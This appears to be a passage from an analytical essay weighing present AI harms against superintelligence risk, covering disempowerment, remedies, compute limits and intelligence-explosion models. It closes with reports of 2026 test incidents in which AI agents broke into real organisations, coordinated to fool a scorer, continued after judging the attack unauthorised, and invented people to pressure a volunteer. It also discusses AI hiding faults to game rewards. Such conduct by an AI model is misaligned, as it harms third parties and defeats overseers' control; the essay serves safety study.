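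States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. *Rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, can be less responsive to their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also had automated police and soldiers, it would no longer have to worry about human ones refusing orders.

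Culture has depended on people to pass on beliefs and customs, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could produce ideas and pass them on to one another, a harmful ideology could spread without healthy human followers.

In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have less and less say in what happens. In the worse one, they eventually cannot afford basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The early stages might look like success. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every job.

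All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so solving alignment would not be enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise places much of the necessary work beyond the technology itself, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can meet their basic needs.

The comparison with oil states gives the argument some historical support, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because it already had strong institutions. Norwegians still pay taxes, do most of the country's work and staff its government, though. No country has yet tested whether democracy can survive when the state needs its citizens for none of these things.

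### Whether societies would correct course

Both accounts need a reason why people would let the damage continue. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience and AI removes 5 points a year, while reforms restore a fixed share of the missing points. If the reforms restore 20% of them each year, the loss levels off at 25 points. If they restore only 5%, the society has lost about 40 points after ten years, and a shock that removes 60 more will destroy it. AI does the same damage each year in both cases, so the outcomes differ because of how strongly people respond.

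Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these accounts include feedback that worsens the damage but omit feedback that would slow it. People who lose from a new technology often organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection from AI. Countries also respond differently. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over how companies deploy AI. Jedlička therefore expects futures to differ from place to place rather than follow the same decline everywhere.

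Resistance fails in both accounts. In Kasirzadeh's analysis, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond by increasing it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and states to use AI to stop protests before they spread.

They also explain how a sensible reform could backfire. A government might tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. People could then afford food, but the reform would make the political problem more serious because they would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

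Jedlička is right that a forecast of decline has to explain why opposition fails everywhere. But his examples do not show that opposition usually works, and he accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Organised conflict over AI could also do serious damage. He expects some of the greatest disruption to come from people's reactions to the approach of very advanced AI, possibly before it arrives.

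Timing may matter most. Workers have the most bargaining power while firms still need them, but wages may be rising then, so few people will see a reason to strike. By the time the losses are obvious, a strike may no longer cost employers much. A failure to correct course is therefore plausible, particularly if countries fear falling behind one another, but not inevitable.

### The danger in the power itself

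*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) gives a different reason for treating the dangers together. Nielsen, a physicist, assumes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that is physically possible, not one with unlimited compute. He thinks the basic danger is the power such a system would give to people or to itself.

He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a virus that could cause a deadly pandemic. A careful developer would train the system to refuse, but an army or a group that publishes its models openly might set different limits, and users can remove safeguards. Researchers including the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to help more with dangerous requests about pathogens.

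Some people would make such requests. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with over 10,000 recruits, tried to bring about an apocalypse in the 1990s. Its members killed dozens of people with the nerve gas sarin, far fewer than they had hoped. Nielsen fears that AI would supply the competence that such groups have usually lacked.

This example draws on Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, the idea that some possible technology would devastate civilisation if anyone discovered it. Nielsen considers an extreme version, a "recipe for ruin" that would be cheap and easy to use. If such a recipe exists, a superintelligence might find it within years instead of centuries. It would then make little difference whether a person or a rogue machine used it.

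This is a good reply to people who dismiss existential risk because they don't believe in a rogue superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect people to keep control of AI as they have of other tools. They could be right, and disaster could still follow if AI gave thousands of people the means to kill millions.

But the argument depends on whether a recipe for ruin exists, which Nielsen admits nobody can prove either way. His small-scale example is fire, since one person can start a ruinous fire at no cost. In 2014 Americans spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion. Defence can therefore cost far more than attack, but a society can live with such a danger if it has time to prepare, and a superintelligence might not leave enough time.

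Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also objected that if one superintelligence came to dominate the world, everything would depend on its aims, so alignment would matter most. Nielsen agrees that alignment matters in that case, but sees it as only one part of making AI safe.

Nielsen's argument connects rogue AI with deliberate misuse more closely than it connects superintelligence with everyday harm. A biased hiring program does not give anyone the means to destroy a city. Someone could accept everything he says about power and still rank superintelligence well above unfair lending decisions.

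### Whether the same remedies work

If the two kinds of risk share causes, measures against one should often help with the other. This is true of incident reporting and outside audits, but less so of securing model weights, holding companies liable and limiting training compute.

Incident reporting lets other companies fix a fault before it harms more people. In July 2025 an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database, and the platform responded by separating live data from development data. Competitors that read about the failure could do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published accounts of models that reached outside computer systems during tests, which could help others build safer test environments for more capable systems. Reports from many industries might also show that harm is building up slowly in a way no single regulator would notice. But reports cannot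 help if the first serious failure is too severe to recover from.

Most countries are not yet well placed to use them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in areas such as reporting incidents and near misses.

Outside audits can reduce both risks by finding problems that a developer missed or hid. An auditor can give a hiring program pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether it treats them differently. Auditors of a more powerful model can test whether it can break into networks or get around its restrictions. These tests require different skills, so hiring an auditor for one does not cover the other. An audit just before release would come too late to prevent an incident during testing, like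 the break-in at Hugging Face, and a system that deceived its testers might pass.

Anyone who copies a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Protecting the weights makes it harder for criminals to misuse existing models and for a superintelligence to copy itself to computers its developers do not control. It would not have helped the Dutch parents, because the tax authority was entitled to use its scoring model. It can also make outside testing harder. Nielsen somewhat reluctantly favours publishing the weights of advanced models, because outsiders can then examine them more thoroughly.

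Liability works best when a court can identify the victim, the cause and the company responsible. A lender that has to compensate people it treated unfairly has a reason to test its software. The incentive weakens as the possible damage grows. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected loss to the world is $1 trillion, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. After extinction there would be no court. Penalties for near misses would help by making companies pay for carelessness before it causes a disaster. Accumulative harm is also difficult for courts, because no single company is responsible when a whole society loses trust in its news.

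Limits on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, could delay a physically possible superintelligence, provided that more capable systems continue to need more compute. A delay would also give societies more time to adapt to gradual disempowerment. But the limits would not correct a biased model that is already in use, and many harmful systems need little compute.

Making society more resilient may help with both risks more than any of these five measures. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay from the days of GPT-3, points out that humanity's chances against a hostile AI depend on the world around it. A dangerous system in a data centre deep in the Amazon jungle could do very little. Hospitals and power companies that secure their networks against today's criminals would also be harder for a superintelligence to attack. The essay suggests that resilience might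 be easier to achieve than alignment.

### Ordering by urgency and consequence

The World Internet Conference proposes setting priorities by judging each situation on its urgency and possible consequences, rather than by ranking whole categories of risk. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Consequences depend on how widely the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether people could reverse it.

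| Situation | Example | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, with local effects | Fraud using cloned voices | Contain it quickly, warn people and help the victims |
| Slow to develop, with widespread effects | Changes in jobs and education | Monitor the effects and adjust training, teaching and support |
| Urgent, with widespread effects that are hard to reverse | Dangerous abilities in a new model | Test before deployment, set limits in advance and keep a way to shut it down |
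| Less urgent, local and easy to correct | Routine errors | Carry out normal checks and review them periodically |

The scheme suits problems whose effects take time to appear. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, an AI tutor that could give direct answers improved their results in mathematics practice. Once the tutor was taken away, these students scored about 17% lower on exams than students who had never used AI. A school that looked only at the practice results would have thought the tutor was working well.

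Risks can also move between categories, so a single ranking of "present" and "future" risks would work badly. An AI system that has shown hacking skills only in a laboratory needs testing before release. If criminals start using those skills, the authorities also need to respond quickly.

Superintelligence is harder to place. It has caused no harm so far, so its urgency depends mostly on how long people have to intervene, which nobody knows. The scheme favours monitoring and gradual adjustment if they have decades, and strict controls now if they have only a few years. The World Internet Conference recommends caution in developing, deploying and using such systems until they are adequately safe and controllable. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far away could apply the same scheme and disagree, so the argument about ranking would continue as an argument about urgency.

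### When the remedies conflict

Some safety work reduces one risk while possibly increasing the other. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, and training encourages the kind they prefer. This made ChatGPT much less likely to offend its users. Nielsen argues that it also helped ChatGPT become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, which drew money and talent into a race towards superintelligence.

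Nielsen believes that many of the alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely. He also says that companies will always find people to do this work because it makes their products more attractive. These claims fit together poorly, because if another researcher would have done the same work, the one who took the job changed little. The accusation is more plausible against the few people who first developed the technique than against the many who joined later. Nielsen advises working on things that markets undersupply, such as better governance and defences against dangerous technologies.

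Controls on superintelligence can create risks of their own. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to nuclear weapons control, and a network of bodies that watch for accumulating harm in particular sectors. Central oversight might prevent a decisive catastrophe, but a government could misuse the same powers to watch its citizens. Nintil similarly warns in an essay that alignment without resilience can produce undesirable imbalances of power, since an obedient superintelligence would leave everyone but its owner defenceless.

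Even where the remedies agree, money and skilled staff are limited. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give accumulating social harms as much attention as the ways a superintelligence might fail. This avoids ranking the risks, but it still divides resources, and shared causes do not show that an equal division is best. The World Internet Conference accepts that limited resources force trade-offs, but its scheme matches each situation to a response without setting a level of spending. Even if people can worry about both dangers at once, a regulator that can afford only one more team must still choose whether to have it audit hiring software or look for signs that a new model is deceiving its testers.

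## How much compute there can be, and what it would add

A regulator that can pay for only one more team has to consider how likely a dangerous superintelligence is, as well as how bad it would be. The likelihood depends largely on compute. Physics rules out literally unbounded compute, but how much there can be depends on money, electricity and whether AI can speed up its own development. Even an enormous amount would be dangerous only if it gave a machine a large advantage over people.

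### What physics allows

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat for each bit it erases, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If a chess machine erased one bit for each of Shannon's 10¹²⁰ lines of play, it would release at least about 3 × 10⁹⁹ joules, more than 10²⁸ times the energy in all the matter of the visible universe.

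Landauer's limit does not settle how much compute there can be, because it applies to erasing information, and a computer can avoid erasing. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd explains that any calculation can be done in reversible steps, as Charles Bennett showed in 1973. In principle, these steps need not release any heat.

Lloyd's own limit concerns speed and is harder to escape. To perform an operation, part of the machine has to change from one state to a clearly different one, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for that change. More energy makes the minimum shorter. A machine with energy *E* can perform at most this many operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant:

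$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

Lloyd imagined a one-kilogram computer that devoted all the energy in its mass to computing. By *E* = *mc*², that energy is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the work among many processors would not raise the total, because each processor would have less energy and run more slowly.

Suppose this computer needed only one operation for each line of play. Shannon's exhaustive search would still take:

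$$\frac{10^{120}}{5.4\times10^{50}\ \text{per second}}\approx 1.8\times10^{69}\ \text{seconds}\approx 6\times10^{61}\ \text{years}$$

Superintelligence with literally unbounded compute cannot occur. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that all the matter in the visible universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations in the 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years since the big bang. That is too few to search chess exhaustively, because there are about 10¹²⁰ lines of play eighty moves long and following each one takes many operations. Hutter's finite agent AIXI*tl* would need far more, since it has roughly 10³⁰¹ candidate programs of up to 1,000 bits.

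Perfect chess also takes less computation than Shannon's search suggests. Once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies. If it always examined the best move first, this shortcut would reduce 10¹²⁰ lines to around 10⁶⁰, which Lloyd's computer could search in about 60 years at one operation per line. No program can identify the best move in advance, so the real saving is smaller. Still, the shortcut can reduce the work by a factor of up to 10⁶⁰, while replacing Shannon's imagined machine with Lloyd's increases the speed by a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁴.

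Shannon also considered a dictionary that gave the right move for every chess position. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, few enough for Lloyd's computer to go through in a microsecond. But its memory could hold only about 2 × 10³¹ bits, far too few to store a move for each position.

Nobody knows how to build such a computer. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and removing its errors would take about as much power as the Sun gives off. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits a thousand times lower for parallel computing and a billion times lower for serial computing. Lloyd estimates that a computer made of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. In a nanosecond, it could perform as many operations as all the world's computers did in two years around 2000.

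A machine can beat every human at chess with far less compute. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the chess program it beat, examined 70 million. AlphaZero examined fewer because it had learned which positions were worth examining.

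Recent programs need little hardware even to learn. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a program from scratch in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips. The training used about 100 billion simulated searches, or one for every 10¹⁰⁹ of Shannon's lines. With 100,000 searches per move, the program reached a rating of 3,251 on a scale based on games against Stockfish. The human record is 2,882 on a different scale, so the two ratings aren't directly comparable, but the program is clearly very strong.

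Physical limits give almost no reason to doubt that a superintelligence with finite compute could exist. Shortages of electricity, chips and money will limit compute long before the laws of physics do.

### How fast compute is growing

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. The paper estimates that training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power and other resources. At the same rate, developers would reach those limits in about six years, around 2031. Beyond that point, they could also run short of chips and data.

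Other trends suggest that growth could slow sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, their share of all chips rises by more than a third every year, which cannot continue forever. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

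*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of a given quality by a factor of three each year. Combined with the growth in hardware, this raises *effective compute* about 13-fold a year. The essay projects that growth will average only about fivefold a year over the following decade, as the supply of hardware tightens.

AI might change this forecast by doing the research itself. It would discover better algorithms, and the same chips could then run more or better AI researchers, which would discover still better algorithms. A runaway version of this process is called a *software-only intelligence explosion* because it would not need new hardware. It would matter greatly for safety, since regulators can count chips and power stations much more easily than they can track ideas spreading inside a company.

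### Whether research needs more chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. If a thousand AI systems propose experiments but the laboratory has chips for only ten, most of them will have to wait. The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, described the problem with this equation:

$$\dot{A}=\theta A^{\phi}F(K,L)^{\lambda}$$

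*A* is the quality of the algorithms, and the dot means its rate of improvement. *F* is the research effort that a laboratory gets from its research compute *K* and its labour *L*, human or AI. The exponent φ captures whether better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find, and λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. θ is a constant.

The answer depends largely on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how well labour can replace compute. In the following example, a laboratory multiplies its labour but keeps its research compute fixed, and the formula weights the two inputs equally.

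| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times as much | 2.00 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 2 | 30 times as much | 2,550 times as much |

When σ is below 1, compute and labour are *complements*, and even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could at most double the effort in this example. An explosion would then require φ to be greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion by themselves. When σ is above 1, the two are *substitutes*, so researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments, and an explosion is possible if φ + λ is greater than 1.

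Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, and the firms bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. The resulting estimate, σ = 2.58, implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

They then tried a model in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current systems. A unit of compute had become cheaper, but these experiments had grown so large that the cost of running one rose faster than wages. The firms still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not replace it with labour. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour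 is useless without extra experiments.

The two results come from the same 27 observations but imply opposite answers. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that every firm's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

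The answer may depend on how much laboratories can learn from small experiments. If researchers can reliably predict how a large model will behave from one a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. But human researchers already do some of this, and in Whitfill and Wu's second model, a fixed advantage of this kind leaves the bottleneck in place. To overcome it, AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments.

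Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they help. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that algorithmic efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year in small models but 2.5-fold in the largest. If training compute stopped growing, AI researchers might then discover good methods that no available machine was large enough to use. Another explanation for the difference is that researchers developed methods for large models because they expected more compute. If they had known they would get no more chips, they might have looked for different methods.

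### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, ask whether AI research could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. In their model it happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

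The ratio *g*ₐ/*g*ᵣ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the ratio at 1. To keep progress steady, laboratories have therefore had to double their research effort each time efficiency doubled.

The last number, about 6.5, measures how much a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises as algorithms improve. The index combines results from many tests. By this estimate, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score.

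The middle number is how much each additional point raises research effort. For the loop to keep going unaided, the 4.5 points gained from one doubling of efficiency must double research effort to produce the next doubling. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

One estimate is that each additional point in a model's score currently adds about 9% to programmers' productivity. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was uncertain. Anthropic's engineers have since said in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, and progress would slow unless companies added people or chips.

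The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people often overestimate how much a tool helps them. Programming is also only part of research. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains would come to only 2% to 4% per point.

But an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, it would be about 15% a point, which would meet the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview's choices about how to proceed in AI research to be better than those of human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models it released in 2025.

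The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, and the present 9% would exceed it. If research effort has recently grown faster than that, the threshold would be higher. Their judgement that the loop is getting stronger but is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, though better data from the companies could overturn it.

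Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that step's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall until AI learned to improve the other step.

The acceleration might also be narrow. Computers can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI can practise finding such algorithms, but it is much harder to check whether a plan for running a government is wise. An AI could become superb at mathematics and at improving software but remain ordinary at much else, in which case it would not be a superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration is more likely to be narrow than broad in the near term, though a discovery that let models learn from much less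 data could broaden it.

Newer theory has not settled how much hardware matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that make AI researchers cheaper to run from those that let them take over more kinds of task. Millions of cheap AI researchers may achieve little if one essential part of the work still requires humans. But the paper does not cover the conditions under which a shortage of compute for training or experiments could prevent an intelligence explosion.

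A superintelligence does not require a self-sustaining loop. Companies are still buying chips, and AI systems that earn money help pay for more. If AI only makes human researchers somewhat faster, progress could continue for years without an intelligence explosion. That progress would depend on hardware that governments can see, and people would have more time to notice problems.

### Forecasts of timing

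Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. This is among the most aggressive forecasts from inside the industry. Clark sees evidence that outsiders do not, but his company benefits if investors expect rapid progress.

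In a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues, also cited by Cunningham and colleagues, over 5,000 company executives described much slower change. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. They were forecasting AI's effect on their own firms, not what the best system in a laboratory could do.

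In a pilot study in August 2025, METR asked a question closer to Clark's, whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median *superforecaster*, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, gave it 8%. They answered before most of the AI research gains of 2026, so they might now give higher figures.

These forecasts could all be right. By 2028, a system might be able to build its successor but lack the chips to do it for months, while most firms have barely changed how they work. None of the forecasts is about superintelligence. Someone who quotes Clark's 60% as the chance of superintelligence by 2028 is assuming that the successor would be much more capable and that its own successors would follow quickly.

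### What more compute buys

Even if a machine could get vastly more compute, each addition might help it less. Without any search, Braun's chess program had a rating of 1,658. Searching 100,000 times before each move raised the rating by 1,593 points, or roughly 95 points on average for each of about 17 doublings. Every further 95 points would take twice as much additional search as the 95 before. At some point the program would reach perfect play and gain nothing more from searching.

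The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that the returns to intelligence fall faster in long-term planning than in short-term tasks. They expected AI to do best at well-defined tasks with quick feedback. In their view, running a company or a country involves so much chance that extra thinking soon stops helping. As evidence, they noted that chief executives are rarely the most intelligent people. They thought people using AI tools for short-term tasks could compete with an AI that had its own long-term aims.

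The mathematics of chaotic systems supports part of this argument. In such a system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast starts with an error *e*, the error doubles every *T* days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*, it remains useful for:

$$t=T\log_2\frac{E}{e}$$

Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when it is wrong by 8 degrees. An initial error of 1 degree reaches 8 degrees after three doublings, or six days. Halving the initial error adds one more doubling, so the forecast stays useful for two more days.

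| Initial error | Days until the forecast is useless |
|---|---|
| 1 degree | 6 |
| 0.5 degrees | 8 |
| 0.25 degrees | 10 |
| A thousandth of a degree | 26 |
| A millionth of a degree | 46 |

A forecaster who is a million times more precise can predict 46 days ahead instead of six. That is a great advantage between the sixth day and the 46th, but afterwards both are guessing. Forecasting a year ahead would require an initial error of around 10⁻⁵⁴ degrees.

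More compute improves this precision slowly. A weather model divides the air into boxes, and halving both the size of the boxes in all three dimensions and the length of the time steps takes 16 times as much calculation. If this halves the error, 10,000 times more compute would halve it a little over three times, adding about a week of foresight in this example. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that training runs could grow by that same factor of 10,000, but no more, before power and other limits intervened. The forecast would also need better measurements from thermometers and satellites, because better calculation cannot correct a bad measurement.

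However, the limit on prediction is less of a limit on control. A pilot cannot forecast every gust of wind but can correct the plane's course after each one. An AI competing with people could similarly act, see what happened and adjust. If it did this faster and slightly better than its opponents every day, its advantage could grow even if it could not accurately forecast the following year. Stockfish usually wins this way, by choosing better moves rather than foreseeing the end of the game.

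A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay agreed that AI could not improve its own performance quickly and without limit, but thought the limits on computation made little difference to the danger, because further research keeps reducing the compute needed for a given result. The commenter also found the evidence about chief executives weak, because companies choose their leaders imperfectly, experience matters a great deal, and competent leaders do tend to be quite intelligent.

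The commenter's more important objection was that AI would not need superhuman foresight to be dangerous. If AI systems were better than people at short tasks, people would need some of them to detect and stop misbehaviour by others. If misalignment were widespread, the systems doing this work might help the others instead, as Karnofsky also warned.

They also doubted that short-term tools would stay short-term. Suppose a company rewards an AI for code that works well during its first hour in use. The AI might learn to hide faults for an hour. When the company discovers the faults weeks later and uses them in training, the AI may stop hiding faults, or it may learn to hide them permanently, in which case the company has taught it to plan much further ahead than the original task required.

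This reply weakens Barak and Edelman's conclusion more than their point about chaos. Long-range plans probably do become unreliable for any planner, even a superintelligence. But their conclusion also requires people to keep control of many AI systems that are good at short tasks, which depends on whether developers can solve misalignment.

### What calculation cannot replace

Even a machine given every law of nature could not work out some facts, because calculating them would take too much compute. For example, one equation describes how the electrons in a salt crystal behave. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom in the crystal together have 28 electrons. Recording the state of those electrons on a grid with ten points in each direction would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the visible universe.

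Physicists therefore use approximations. The computing time of one common method grows with the cube of the number of electrons, while that of a more accurate method grows with the fourth power. If the more accurate method takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it takes about two years for 1,000 and 19,000 years for 10,000. With 10,000 times more compute, a physicist using this method could study a system only ten times as large in the same time.

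Learning from data can sometimes reduce the amount of calculation a problem needs. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, solved many cases that seemed to need impractical amounts of calculation. But it learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had measured in laboratories. It shows that an AI can get far more out of existing experiments, though it still depended on them.

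Other facts are impossible to calculate because the machine lacks the information. It can't work out from theory which impurities are in a particular block of silicon, or what happened this morning to a person it wants to persuade. It has to measure, ask or guess. A plan to build an entirely new weapon would contain many such gaps, and the machine would have to run experiments to fill them. Experiments take time, need equipment and sometimes fail in ways that people notice.

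Defenders of the superintelligence scenario can reply that people face the same gaps, and that a machine does not need perfect knowledge if it learns more than its opponents from every experiment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. If such small differences matter so much, a system well beyond the human range could have an enormous advantage, at least in fields where thinking limits progress more than experiments do.

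The reply is persuasive for work such as mathematics and software, where a computer can test ideas quickly. It is weaker for biology and manufacturing, where even a brilliant researcher has to wait for cells to grow or machinery to arrive. A takeover that depended on new biological weapons would take longer and give people more chances to discover it. But a system that companies already used to run their laboratories could conduct many of its experiments as part of its ordinary work.

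## Whether failures of existing systems are evidence about superintelligence

There is no established rule for extrapolating from existing systems to superintelligence. An engineer who tows a model ship through a tank, by contrast, knows how to convert the forces on the model into forces on the full-size ship. When an existing system breaks its restrictions, we learn that training can produce this behaviour, but whether a much stronger system would do the same depends on why the weaker one did it.

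Greater intelligence would remove some causes of failure. A system that does harm because it misunderstands its situation would do less harm if it understood better. But a system that understands its restrictions and breaks them to get a higher score would become more dangerous as its abilities grew. The main incidents of 2026 include both kinds of failure. They involve machines with finite compute, so they are evidence about a physically possible superintelligence, not about an agent with unbounded compute.

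### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never planned to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and both ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on deployed systems. Each agent had to exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access.

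About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another.

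Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce any flag without doing the task. But they had read a paper about the test and expected the automatic scorer to check how they got the flag. METR inferred that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions as an explanation, though it agrees that many agents kept attacking after they had the right flag. These agents gained nothing by continuing, because OpenAI's scorer did not check the method.

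According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and then carried on. Others refused, including one that called it "clearly unethical".

METR's account of the motive is the best available, but its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long records of agents' work, more than they could read. So they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

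### Three more cases

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July. The company had searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. These models were also under test, without the safeguards of the deployed versions. Anthropic had told them to find a flag in a simulated network with no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected to it.

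In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found one more incident, from January 2026, in test runs that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

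The three models in the July disclosure responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real company but continued in all four of its runs. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The newest model stopped. This is encouraging, but Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

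The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests. It had set seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The models ran without their safeguards against hacking, and AISI had deliberately given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

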